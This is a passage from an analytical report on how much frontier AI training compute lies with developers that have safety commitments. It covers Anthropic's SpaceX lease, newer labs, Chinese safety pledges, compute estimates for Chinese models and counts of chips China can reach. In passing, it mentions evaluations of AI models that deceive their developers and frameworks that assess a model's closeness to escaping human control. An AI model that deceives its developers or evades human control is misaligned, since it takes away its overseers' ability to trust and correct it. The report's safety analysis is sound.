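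The terms of Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX come from the two companies' filings for their stock-market listings. IT之家's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026), a Chinese report based on Reuters, gives the rent as $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a discount for the first two months. The agreement also covers capacity at Colossus 2. At that rent Anthropic would pay at least $42.5 billion over the full term, and its own filing gives a maximum of $84.5 billion. Anthropic can end the agreement on three months' notice.

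The lease does not affect a count by owner, in which SpaceXAI keeps its 3% of the world's chips. In a count by user, applying the lease to the December 2025 estimates would cut SpaceXAI's compute from 615,000 to 339,000 H100e and raise Anthropic's from 1,190,000 to 1,466,000. The total for the five largest laboratories would stay at 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the world's running chips. If xAI counts as uncommitted, however, the lease would raise the published share from 34% to 36%, although no company has made a new commitment.

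A lease to a developer with no framework would lower the share instead, and Colossus 1 is large enough for this to matter. Running at a third of its peak speed, it could repeat Grok-3's training in about two months. Anthropic says it will use the capacity to serve its subscribers, so the lease probably adds little directly to its training, though it may free other chips for research.

Leases also make it harder to tell who used which chips in the past. Epoch AI's record of the largest data centres over time lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1 in September 2024 and February 2025, long before the lease. Past shares calculated from that record will count compute that xAI was using for Grok as covered by Anthropic's framework.

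SpaceX may come to depend on income from renting out compute. Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*, reported in November that these rentals bring in more than half of the company's revenue, and that Musk had warned they might be more profitable than developing new AI. Anthropic and Google both have safety frameworks. If SpaceX trained fewer models of its own, xAI's framework would cover less compute and theirs would cover more.

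### Other newcomers outside China

The next table lists the other new laboratories, along with a few established companies that have only recently started training large models. The compute figures are Epoch AI's and run to mid-2025, except for Grok 4. The commitments come mainly from METR's list of December 2025.

| Developer | Largest estimated run (FLOP) | Signed at Seoul | Published framework | Commitments as of |
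|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | About 5 × 10^26 (Grok 4) | May 2024 | Yes, final version from August 2025 | June 2026 |
| Mistral | 2.1 × 10^25 (Mistral Large 2) | May 2024 | No | June 2026 |
| Aramco | 1.1 × 10^25 (Metabrain) | No | None listed | December 2025 |
| Inflection | 1.0 × 10^25 (Inflection-2 and 2.5) | May 2024 | No | December 2025 |
| Microsoft, own models | None listed | May 2024 | Yes | December 2025 |
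| Magic | None listed | February 2025 | Yes | December 2025 |
| Reflection AI | None listed | No | None listed | December 2025 |
| Safe Superintelligence | None listed | No | None listed | December 2025 |
| Thinking Machines Lab | None listed | No | None listed | December 2025 |

Inflection signed the commitments at Seoul in May 2024, after it had largely stopped developing frontier models. Two months earlier, Microsoft hired two of Inflection's founders and most of its staff, including the people who had trained its models, and Inflection turned to selling AI services to businesses. It had still not published a framework at the end of 2025, though Microsoft now has one. Inflection's signature adds 1.6 points to the signed share but is weak evidence about any future training run.

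Those hires formed the core of Microsoft's own model team. In August 2025, Microsoft announced MAI-1-preview, a language model trained on about 15,000 H100s. At a third of peak speed, that many chips perform 10^25 FLOP in about 23 days, so the run may well have crossed the threshold. The model came too late to be included in Epoch AI's list. Counting it would raise the published share, because Microsoft has a safety framework.

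Mistral is the most active developer in the table that has signed safety commitments but not published a framework. Epoch AI estimated the training compute of Mistral's first Large model from its reported training cost and a cloud company's rental prices, and the estimate is just above the threshold. Mistral has since released other models, including Large 4 in October 2026. It came last of the nine companies in the July index, with a score of 0.33, and the reviewers wrote that its leaders consistently play down the risks of frontier AI. Mistral may have an unpublished framework, since it signed the safety chapter of the EU Code.

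The last three companies in the table are the most likely to repeat xAI's path. Former Google DeepMind researchers founded Reflection AI in 2024. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024, and Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, launched Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025. None of the three companies was an established developer when the first companies signed at Seoul, and none was among the four that signed later.

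Each of these laboratories had raised at least $2 billion by the end of 2025. At the rental prices used earlier, a tenth of that would pay for a final run of roughly 8 × 10^25 to 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, well above the EU threshold and close to California's. A run as large as Grok-3 would cost about $0.8 billion to $1.2 billion. If one such run by a developer without a framework were added to the list of known models, the published share would fall from 88% to 64%.

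California's law might not close this gap. It requires developers to publish a framework only if they have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and have annual revenue above $500 million. A laboratory funded by investors, with revenue below that threshold, could train a model larger than Grok-3 without having to publish a framework.

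## Chinese developers: their pledges and their training runs

By mid-2026 outside trackers had found no published safety framework at any of China's leading AI developers, although most had signed a safety pledge. The share of Chinese frontier training compute held by committed developers therefore depends almost entirely on which commitments count. Across the largest estimated training runs of six leading Chinese developers, the share is zero if only published frameworks count, 38% (from one company) if pledges signed at Seoul count, and 96% if a Chinese industry pledge of December 2024 counts as well.

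Chinese developers account for only about 7% of the compute in the list of known runs up to mid-2025, so these choices barely change the worldwide share. But Chinese models trail the American frontier by only about seven months on average, so the share of compute understates how much of the world's AI capability lies outside safety frameworks.

### Three signatures at Seoul, seventeen at home

Zhipu was the only Chinese developer of frontier models to sign the Seoul Commitments in May 2024. The organisers had approached other Chinese companies before the summit, according to Singer's *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025). MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025. Later that year, AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) found that none of the three had fulfilled the commitments, which centre on publishing a framework with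 thresholds for intolerable risk.

Many more companies signed a domestic pledge. The AI Industry Alliance, a Chinese industry body, launched it on 24 December 2024. A think tank of the industry ministry, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), runs the Alliance's secretariat. The China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) lists 17 signatories:

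- the model start-ups DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI;
- Alibaba, its affiliate Ant Group, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, and Volcano Engine, which is ByteDance's cloud business;
- the older AI companies iFlytek, SenseTime, Megvii and Fourth Paradigm;
- the security company 360 and the AI arm of China Telecom;
- China Mobile.

The list includes all three Chinese Seoul signatories but not Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, or Xiaomi, which makes the MiMo models. The Alliance called the 17 the "first companies to sign", so others may have joined since.

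The signatories made six promises. They will appoint a leader and a team for AI safety, and manage risks throughout a model's development and use. They will have specialists attack each model before its release or update to find weaknesses. They will protect training data against tampering and users' data against leaks. They will test their infrastructure for security holes. They will tell the public about their models' abilities, limits and risks. They will research the dangers of newer applications such as AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) and robots, including "uncontrollable elements".

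Much of the Chinese pledge resembles the Seoul text, and Singer thinks the wording is close enough to suggest that the drafters used that text as their model. The Chinese pledge covers data and infrastructure in more detail. It also includes a promise, absent from the Seoul text, to take "appropriate safety measures" when releasing a model openly. This promise matters because Chinese developers often publish their models' weights.

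The main difference is that Seoul signatories promised to set limits on risk and, in the extreme case, to halt, whereas signatories of the Chinese pledge do not have to say what would make them halt. They promise to set "realistic safety risk baselines" and to disclose their safety measures in general terms, but they do not have to publish a framework that outsiders could compare with their conduct. Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive while the government was trying to show that it welcomed AI and would not repeat its earlier crackdown on technology companies.

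CAICT, a government body, asked the pledge's signatories to report by 15 March 2025 on their safety teams and test datasets, according to *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. CAICT pointed to the frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic and encouraged companies to share how they evaluate risks. Working groups of the Alliance produced an earlier joint pledge in 2019 and 2020, and Singer traces China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes back to it.

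### The second round and the Shanghai framework

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of universities, state-backed laboratories and think tanks, launched a revised version at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, with CAICT in the lead. This version, the *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), keeps the first five promises nearly word for word and adds a seventh, on international cooperation and wider access to AI.

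The sixth promise changed more. It now commits companies to assess how people might misuse AI in frontier fields and to prevent misuse in "high-risk scenarios". That brings it closer to Western frameworks, which devote much of their text to biological weapons and cyberattacks. But the revision also dropped the mention of agents, robots and uncontrollable elements, so it covers loss of control less well than before.

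AI Frontiers reported that DeepSeek was conspicuously absent from this second round. That is hard to interpret because the published text names the research institutes behind it but no company signatories. CAICT said its next step was to work with the companies that had signed on disclosing and testing their practices. DeepSeek remains a signatory to the 2024 pledge, which has nearly the same terms, so its absence is at most weak evidence that it has changed its position on safety.

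At the same conference, Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, the nearest Chinese equivalent to a Western safety framework. It sets out a detailed process for monitoring and managing severe risks. They also tested Chinese and foreign models against it, partly with software from the UK's AI Security Institute. AI Frontiers called this a significant step because Chinese evaluators had previously done little work on weapons of mass destruction or on models that deceive their developers.

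The framework does not increase the published share, because Shanghai AI Lab has no model on the list of training runs above 10^25 FLOP, and companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek have not adopted the framework as their own. It does make writing their own easier, since a Chinese company no longer has to start from an American document.

### The position in 2026

In its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute found no published framework at Zhipu, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud. Zhipu scored 0.88 out of 4.3, Alibaba Cloud 0.87 and DeepSeek 0.47, an F. Of the three, only Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments, and it scored almost the same as Alibaba Cloud, which suggests that signing has made little practical difference so far.

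Chinese developers may do more safety work than they publish. A person familiar with the matter told the South China Morning Post in 2025 that DeepSeek had evaluated its own models for "frontier risks". The newspaper noted that Chinese companies, unlike American ones, do not announce the results of such tests. Unpublished tests can still prevent harm, but they cannot count towards a share based on what outsiders can check.

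There have been signs of more safety work since June 2026. The headlines of Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* mention a staged release of Zhipu's GLM-5.3 in September. In October they mention a new safety department at ByteDance and curbs on cyber-offence in Moonshot's Kimi. No headline up to late October mentions a company publishing a safety framework. A framework from Alibaba or DeepSeek would probably have made a headline, but one from a smaller developer might not have.

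### What state rules cover

Chinese companies adopt fewer voluntary rules partly because the state regulates them more. Since August 2023, China's interim measures on generative AI have required companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a service that could influence opinion. A developer that fails to do so cannot legally launch the service. The Seoul agreement imposes no comparable penalty on its signatories.

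State rules also apply to every Chinese developer, including Moonshot and Xiaomi, which did not sign the 2024 pledge. If being regulated counted as a safety commitment, developers with commitments would hold 100% of China's frontier training compute.

There are good reasons not to count compliance with China's interim measures on generative AI as a safety commitment. The measures apply to services for the public in China and exempt models that a company develops without offering them there. A company can therefore train a very large model, test it badly and use it internally without being subject to the measures, a gap that safety frameworks exist partly to cover. The required assessments also focus heavily on prohibited content, whereas a framework is meant to assess how close a model is to helping someone build a weapon or escaping human control.

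When Beijing later added AI to an existing cybersecurity law, it created no new binding duties for developers, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. The government has instead made laws about particular products, such as the ban on AI partners for minors that Concordia AI reported in 2026.

Technical standards come closer to what frameworks do. In January 2025, TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, published a draft plan for 24 current and future standards, including planned ones on loss of control, alignment and risk assessment. CAICT runs safety assessments that companies can register for, and ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) reported the first batch of that year. Thirteen companies have also signed a separate set of commitments on AI agents, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. Beijing has not yet made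 the standards on severe risks mandatory. Doing so could bring all Chinese frontier training under common rules faster than persuading each company to write its own.

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers attributed the Chinese companies' ratings largely to the regulatory environment and described deferring entirely to government guidance as "complete passivity" towards the most extreme risks. That criticism is fair as a judgement of the companies, but it is a weaker guide to how safe Chinese AI is overall, which also depends on how regulators use their authority.

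### How much compute the Chinese models took

The table combines four runs from Epoch AI's list of large models with later estimates from Epoch AI's data on model capabilities. All the figures are outside estimates, because a true measurement would need the developers' own records. An estimate is "firm" if the developer disclosed enough for analysts to count the operations with some confidence, and "inferred" if it relies on assumptions about the model's size, data or test scores.

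| Model | Developer | Estimated compute (10^25 FLOP) | Status | Signed at Seoul | Signed Chinese pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Plus | Zhipu | 3.6 | Inferred from test scores | Yes | Yes |
| GLM-4.5 | Zhipu | 0.44 | Firm | Yes | Yes |
| Doubao-pro | ByteDance | 2.5 | Inferred | No | Yes, through Volcano Engine |
| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba | 1.5 | Inferred, speculative | No | Yes |
| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba | 0.48 | Inferred, likely | No | Yes |
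| Pangu Ultra | Huawei | 1.1 | Firm | No | Yes |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | 0.42 | Inferred, likely | No | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 0.34 | Firm | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | Unknown, perhaps 0.5 to 0.9 | Rough calculation below | No | Yes |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | Unknown | No estimate | No | No |
| MiMo | Xiaomi | Unknown | No estimate | No | No |

The only Chinese models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, the frontier threshold, are GLM-4-Plus, Doubao-pro, Qwen3-Max and Pangu Ultra. DeepSeek-V3, the base for the R1 model that set off a stock market sell-off in January 2025, used about a third of that much compute.

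The newest models in Epoch AI's data date from December 2025, four months before DeepSeek released V4. A rough figure for V4 is still possible, using the formula of 6 FLOP per weight per token. China AI Dispatch's *After the Banquet* gives the larger version, V4 Pro, 1.6 trillion weights, of which 49 billion are in use for any one token. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion, and its estimated compute corresponds to about 15 trillion tokens of training data. If DeepSeek trained V4 Pro on the same amount, the run took:

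6 × 49 billion × 15.3 trillion ≈ 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP

With twice as much data, the figure would be 9 × 10^24. V4 Pro would reach the frontier threshold if it were trained on about 34 trillion tokens. These estimates leave out the later stage of training, in which the model learns by trial and error, so the true total is probably somewhat higher.

A count of operations doesn't depend on the hardware, which is in dispute for V4. US officials have asserted that DeepSeek trained V4 on smuggled Blackwell chips, a newer Nvidia generation that the United States bars from sale to China. Chris McGuire pointed out in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) that DeepSeek's technical report does not say which chips it used for training, although its report on V3 did. That omission is consistent with the allegation but doesn't prove it.

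ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* (2026) agrees that DeepSeek trained the model on Nvidia chips but describes the company as stuck with the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100. It also quotes the Chinese outlet 36Kr, which attributed V4's delay partly to moving the training software from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's Ascend chips, and reported a serious training failure in mid-2025. DeepSeek did adapt V4 to run on Ascend chips once trained, and Huawei has confirmed that its systems support the model. Commentators sometimes confuse running V4 on Huawei's chips with training it on them, but a developer can train a model on other chips and still run it on Huawei's.

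The dispute prevents analysts from checking the estimate in the usual way, by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the running time. A Blackwell chip does about two and a half times the work of an H100, so even if analysts knew the number of chips, the range would be wide. The total would also omit any failed runs.

### The share under three definitions

To treat developers equally, the calculation below counts only each one's largest estimated run. In units of 10^25 FLOP, these are GLM-4-Plus (3.6), Doubao-pro (2.5), Qwen3-Max (1.5), Pangu Ultra (1.1), Kimi K2 Thinking (0.42) and DeepSeek-V3 (0.34), for a total of 9.46.

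Zhipu is the only Seoul signatory in the group, so the signed share is 3.6 ÷ 9.46, or 38%. MiniMax and 01.AI have no model on Epoch AI's list of large runs. If the Chinese pledge is counted as equal, ByteDance, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek are added, only Moonshot is left out, and the share rises to 9.04 ÷ 9.46, or 96%. The published share is zero. The last column applies the same definitions to the 25 known runs worldwide, which took 124.2 units.

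| What counts as a commitment | Six Chinese developers | Known runs worldwide, to mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A published framework | 0% | 88% |
| A Seoul signature | 38% | 96% |
| A Seoul signature or the Chinese pledge | 96% | 99% |

The share of compute held by developers with safety commitments varies by 11 percentage points worldwide and by 96 in China, depending on how a commitment is defined. Under the widest definition, Aramco is the only developer on the worldwide list without one.

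The Chinese signed share also depends heavily on the compute estimate for GLM-4-Plus, which Epoch AI inferred from test scores. Zhipu's later GLM-4.5 has a much firmer estimate, about an eighth as large. Using that instead cuts the signed share from 38% to 7%. The share that includes the Chinese pledge falls only to 93%, because it depends on many companies.

| Change to the sum | Seoul signature | Seoul signature or Chinese pledge |
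|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 96% |
| GLM-4.5 in place of GLM-4-Plus | 7% | 93% |
| ByteDance not counted as a signatory | 38% | 69% |
| Kimi K3 and a MiMo model at 10^25 FLOP each | 33% | 82% |
| Kimi K3 and a MiMo model at 5 × 10^25 FLOP each | 19% | 47% |

ByteDance has its own row because its cloud business, Volcano Engine, signed the pledge. Volcano Engine sells access to the Doubao models, but its promise may not bind the team that trains them. The last two rows use invented figures for Kimi K3 and MiMo, since neither has an estimate. They show that the Chinese pledge's high coverage depends on Moonshot and Xiaomi training fairly small models. If either company catches up with the largest Chinese runs, the pledge will cover a much smaller share of compute.

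The domestic pledge and a Seoul signature seem to differ less in practice than on paper, and may be about equally useful for predicting what a company will do. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI all promised at Seoul to publish a framework but had not done so by late 2025, while a ministry's think tank was at least asking signatories of the domestic pledge for progress reports.

The pledges are not equally strong, however. A commitment to stop is useful because outsiders can tell when a company has broken it. The Chinese pledge sets no danger threshold, so nobody could show that Alibaba had broken it by training a dangerous model. Of the three Chinese figures, the published share of zero is therefore the best measure of how far promises to restrain frontier training extend. The 96% mainly shows that most large Chinese developers are willing to sign a pledge.

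### Little compute, a short lag

Every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index since 2023 has come from the United States. The index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Chinese models have reached the same scores seven months later on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. For instance, DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, scored 144.6, about the same as OpenAI's o4-mini from April.

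The gap in compute is much larger. The table compares some 2025 models that have training compute estimates in the index data.

| Model | Developer | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January | 4.0 × 10^24 | 139.3 |
| Grok 3 | xAI | February | 3.5 × 10^26 | 138.7 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.4 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | Alibaba | July | 4.8 × 10^24 | 145.3 |
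| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | August | 4.9 × 10^24 | 139.6 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | November | 4.2 × 10^24 | 145.1 |

Grok 3 took nearly 90 times as much compute as DeepSeek-R1 and scored no higher. Grok 4 took about 100 times as much as Alibaba's Qwen3 model and beat it by two points, which is within the uncertainty of the scores. (The list of large runs puts Grok 3 at 4.6 × 10^26. The lower figure would reduce the worldwide published share by about one point.)

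xAI's models exaggerate the contrast, since Epoch AI thinks they are probably inefficient for their size. GPT-5 is a fairer comparison, with about 14 times the compute of Qwen3 and a lead of nearly five points, although its estimate is speculative. Nor is efficiency a Chinese speciality. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b matched DeepSeek-R1 on about the same amount of compute, seven months later.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers three explanations for how developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute stay so close to them. They might invent better algorithms, but rich laboratories can run more experiments and pay more for researchers. They might copy the leaders' ideas, as several laboratories did within months of OpenAI's first reasoning model. But the leaders can copy ideas too, and a copier still has to spend months on a new training run. The paper presents distillation, in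 which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one, as the most convincing explanation.

Epoch AI acknowledges that the evidence for distillation is patchy. DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. A version with 32 billion weights scored 94.3% on MATH, a set of competition problems, against 97.3% for R1. On GPQA, which tests graduate-level science, it scored 62.1% against R1's 71.5%, and the smallest version, with 1.5 billion weights, scored 33.8%. Distillation seems to pass on narrow skills with little compute, but broad knowledge less well. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation reduces the compute needed by several times, which would narrow a tenfold gap without closing it.

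Distillation also distorts the share of compute directly. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. If that is true, some of their models' capability came from compute that is counted as Anthropic's. Anthropic's safety framework covers what Claude may do for its users, but it does not apply to a Chinese model that learned from Claude and that other people can download and modify.

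The lag might grow, since American developers are building much larger data centres. Zhipu's Tang Jie has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. DeepSeek's own paper puts V4 three to six months behind the best models, while ChinaTalk's writers thought the gap felt larger. An index of general benchmarks is also an imperfect measure of danger. A Chinese model could match an American one in mathematics and coding and still know much less about viruses, or the reverse.

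The developers with the most compute will probably reach dangerous capabilities first, and nearly all of them have safety frameworks. But compute is a poor guide to who will have those capabilities a year later. If an American laboratory finds that a new model can help build a weapon and withholds it, the average lag suggests that a Chinese developer will reach the same general level about seven months later, possibly with no published rule about what to do next.

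At least seven Chinese developers now release highly capable models with open weights, according to *Red Lines* (2026), a report on the risks that Chinese AI poses to US national security. Only three Chinese companies signed the safety commitments at Seoul. Releasing weights is hard to reverse, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

If Zhipu, ByteDance and Huawei all published frameworks, the share of frontier training compute worldwide held by developers with published frameworks would rise only from 88% to 95%. The share would not change if DeepSeek and Moonshot published frameworks, because neither has an estimated run of 10^25 FLOP or more.

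## How much compute Chinese developers can reach

By early 2026, Chinese companies could use roughly 2.8 million H100 equivalents (H100e) of AI compute, a little under half of what the five largest American laboratories had. Even if all of it went to frontier AI, the five laboratories would hold about 69% of the combined total. Chinese developers account for only about 7% of the compute in the list of known training runs, so they could do much more frontier training than they have so far.

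The 2.8 million figure is less certain than the American ones. About half of it is smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and nobody publishes full records of either.

### Counting the chips

In *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, the first part of a ChinaTalk series from April 2026, Zakaria added up the chips that Chinese companies had imported legally, smuggled, made in China or rented abroad.

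| Source of chips | Estimate (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Vendors' reported sales |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | Indictments, press reports and a simulation |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | Company reports and Epoch AI's data on Huawei |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | Known overseas projects and a simulation |
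| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | |

Legal imports are the best-documented part of the estimate, because Nvidia and AMD report their sales to investors. Chinese companies bought about 198,000 A100s before the first US export controls in October 2022. Nvidia then designed the A800 and H800 for China, with slower links between chips than the A100 and H100 but almost the same arithmetic speed, and sold about 237,000 of them before the US restricted those too. Its next chip for China, the H20, had only about 15% of the H200's speed but high memory bandwidth, which suits it to serving users. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100e. This figure understates their value for inference but fairly reflects their value for training.

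Huawei supplied more than three-quarters of the Chinese-made compute, and the rest came from Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon, Hygon and five smaller chipmakers. The chip count is fairly reliable, but converting it to H100e assumes that the chips perform as advertised. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek could not complete a training run for its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, even after Huawei sent engineers to help. For frontier training, 904,000 H100e is probably too high.

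Zakaria started from an estimate by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. CNAS (2025) put smuggled chips at 1% to 40% of the training compute China acquired that year, with a median of 10%. Zakaria's simulation for 2025 gave a median of 312,000 H100e. He had raised that median by 30%, from 240,000, because of a single case in which US prosecutors accused Supermicro employees of diverting billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia servers.

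Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher total of 660,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI estimated smuggling in two ways. First, it listed alleged export diversions totaling about 282,000 H100e, nine-tenths of that in cases involving Supermicro employees and Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. It then adjusted for false allegations and assumed that outsiders detect about a quarter of all diversion, which gave a median of 530,000. Second, it multiplied the likely number of black-market sellers in China by the chips each one sells, which gave a median of 700,000. The two medians are fairly close, but the detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 80%.

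Rented chips are the largest part of the total, and the estimate for them is the least certain. Zakaria gave each known overseas project a range of possible sizes and applied a multiplier to account for undiscovered projects. The biggest unknown is the ByteDance–Oracle cluster in Johor, Malaysia. He asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their compute serves Chinese companies, and none would tell him. According to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, about 9 million of the 20 million H100e sold from 2022 to 2025 were available to rent. Zakaria's figure would mean that Chinese customers rent about 11% of those, which is plausible but does little to confirm his estimate.

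His overall 90% interval is probably too wide. Its ends are almost exactly the sums of the four low ends and the four high ends, so the total would reach 4.8 million only if all four estimates were much too low. If the four errors are independent, the 90% interval is probably about 2.2 million to 4 million.

### Counting the workloads

In *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, the second part of the series, Corvino estimated how many chips China's AI systems need from the amount of work they do. He calculated that serving users and running other finished models takes about 237,000 H100e working around the clock. The largest share, about 50,000, serves businesses that pay for access to models. Corvino estimated American business use partly from OpenAI's disclosures about its biggest customers and assumed that Chinese use was 40% as large. He allowed another 45,000 for surveillance, military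 and industrial systems, the estimate he trusts least.

For training, he started from the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for V3, added half again because he suspects that Chinese laboratories under-report, and scaled up to 20 developers and state-linked organisations. That gave about 298 million H100e-hours a year for the whole country. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 alone is 246 million. Corvino assumed that each training chip works for four months a year at 80% utilisation, which supplies 2,336 hours:

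298 million ÷ 2,336 ≈ 128,000 H100e for training

237,000 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 431,000 H100e for inference, if those chips are busy 55% of the time

(431,000 + 128,000) ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million H100e

The 20% in the last step is Corvino's guess at the share of China's chips that are working at any moment. Many of the others are in transit, newly installed or in reserve. If the share were 10%, the total would be 5.6 million chips, and if it were 30%, the total would be 1.9 million.

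Zakaria and Corvino did not compare numbers until both had finished, so neither copied the other. Their agreement could still be luck, and Corvino acknowledges that they could both be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out. His result matches Zakaria's only because he chose 20% from a range that allows a threefold difference.

The last step also seems to count idle chips twice. The 559,000 chips that Corvino divides by 20% already include inference chips that sit idle 45% of the time and training chips that sit idle for most of the year. Only about 271,000 are working on average, and dividing that number by 20% gives about 1.4 million. The agreement therefore shows that China's total is probably in the low millions, but it doesn't confirm 2.8 million.

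The evidence is better for chips inside China. The first three parts of Zakaria's estimate total about 1.8 million H100e, or 9% of the world's 20 million. Epoch AI puts Chinese owners' share at just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips, which it now lists separately. Adding the 660,000 H100e of smuggled chips brings Epoch AI's total to about 1.7 million. The two estimates are not independent, because Zakaria took many of his sales figures from Epoch AI.

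In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* used customs records, a more independent check, to estimate that about 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022 had ended up in China and 72% in the United States. A reader of Zakaria's article pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaFLOP per second at the end of 2025. That equals about 1.6 million H100s if the speech meant 16-bit arithmetic, or about 0.8 million if it meant 8-bit. No comparable check exists for the roughly one million chips rented abroad.

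### The five laboratories against all Chinese compute

The five largest laboratories used about 6.1 million H100e at the end of 2025 and, unlike the leading Chinese developers, have all published safety frameworks. If Chinese companies moved all their compute to frontier AI, the five would hold:

6.127 million ÷ (6.127 million + 2.8 million) ≈ 69%

| Chinese compute counted | H100e | Share held by the five laboratories |
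|---|---|---|
| Zakaria's central estimate | 2.8 million | 69% |
| Low end of his range | 1.8 million | 77% |
| High end of his range | 4.8 million | 56% |
| Epoch AI's smuggling estimate in place of his | 3.0 million | 67% |
| Only chips already running, if 80% are | 2.2 million | 73% |

This comparison leaves out every other developer, including Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral, so 69% is not a share of the world's frontier compute. The last row is arguably fairer than the first, because the American figure covers chips in use while the Chinese figure includes chips bought but not yet installed. Uncertainty about the American total widens the range a little further, to 52–81%.

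China could not easily move every chip to frontier AI. Companies would have to stop using them for product recommendations, surveillance and business customers, and combine many kinds of chip spread across many owners. Corvino's figures suggest that current use is far from that extreme. If the five laboratories used half their compute for research and training, as OpenAI did in 2025, that would be about 3.1 million H100e. Corvino's estimate for all of China is 128,000, which would give the five laboratories 96% of the total. That share is probably too high, because he scaled up his estimate from a model that DeepSeek trained in 2024.

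### Rented chips and American rules

A Chinese developer that rents chips abroad can copy its data to one foreign data centre and do all the training there. Zakaria doubted that Chinese companies could use rented chips for large training runs because of the delay in sending data over long distances, but that delay would be a problem for a run split between distant sites. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), which is based on visits to Shanghai's World AI Conference in July, found that Chinese frontier training still relied largely on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which developers reached through partners abroad. If so, rented chips matter more to frontier training than any other part of the compute Chinese developers can reach.

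Chinese companies can generally rent chips abroad legally. US export controls restrict where the chips can go, but as of April 2026 they mostly did not stop a Chinese company from using chips in Malaysia over the internet. Zakaria wants cloud companies to be required to identify their customers, as the Biden administration proposed in January 2024, and also points to a bill called the Remote Access Security Act. According to Graylin and colleagues, in the summer of 2026 the Commerce Department was preparing a replacement for its broader rule on AI chip exports, and Congress was considering a bill to write tighter limits on sales to China into law.

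Ending all Chinese rentals would cut Zakaria's total to 1.8 million and raise the five laboratories' share to 77%. A rule that only required cloud companies to identify their customers would not change the share, but it would replace the weakest part of the estimate with records.

### H200 sales

The Trump administration announced in December 2025 that it would let Nvidia sell the H200 to China. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* describes the H200 as the most powerful AI chip the administration had ever approved for the country. A month earlier, the administration had decided against allowing sales of a version of the newer Blackwell, according to IFP's *Assessing the impacts of exporting the H200 or H100 AI chips* (2025). Nvidia received licences but had not shipped any H200s to China by the end of January 2026, and Zakaria left pending orders out of his count.

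An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, or as nearly seven H20s. A million H200s would raise the Chinese total to 3.8 million H100 equivalents and lower the five laboratories' share to 62%. Cutting the share to half would take about 3.3 million H200s. The effect would be smaller if legal sales replaced some smuggling.

### Huawei's shortage of memory

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. These chips would provide about 880,000 H100 equivalents of compute. That is almost as much as all the Chinese-made compute in Zakaria's count, but less than 4% of the 23 million H100 equivalents that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia.

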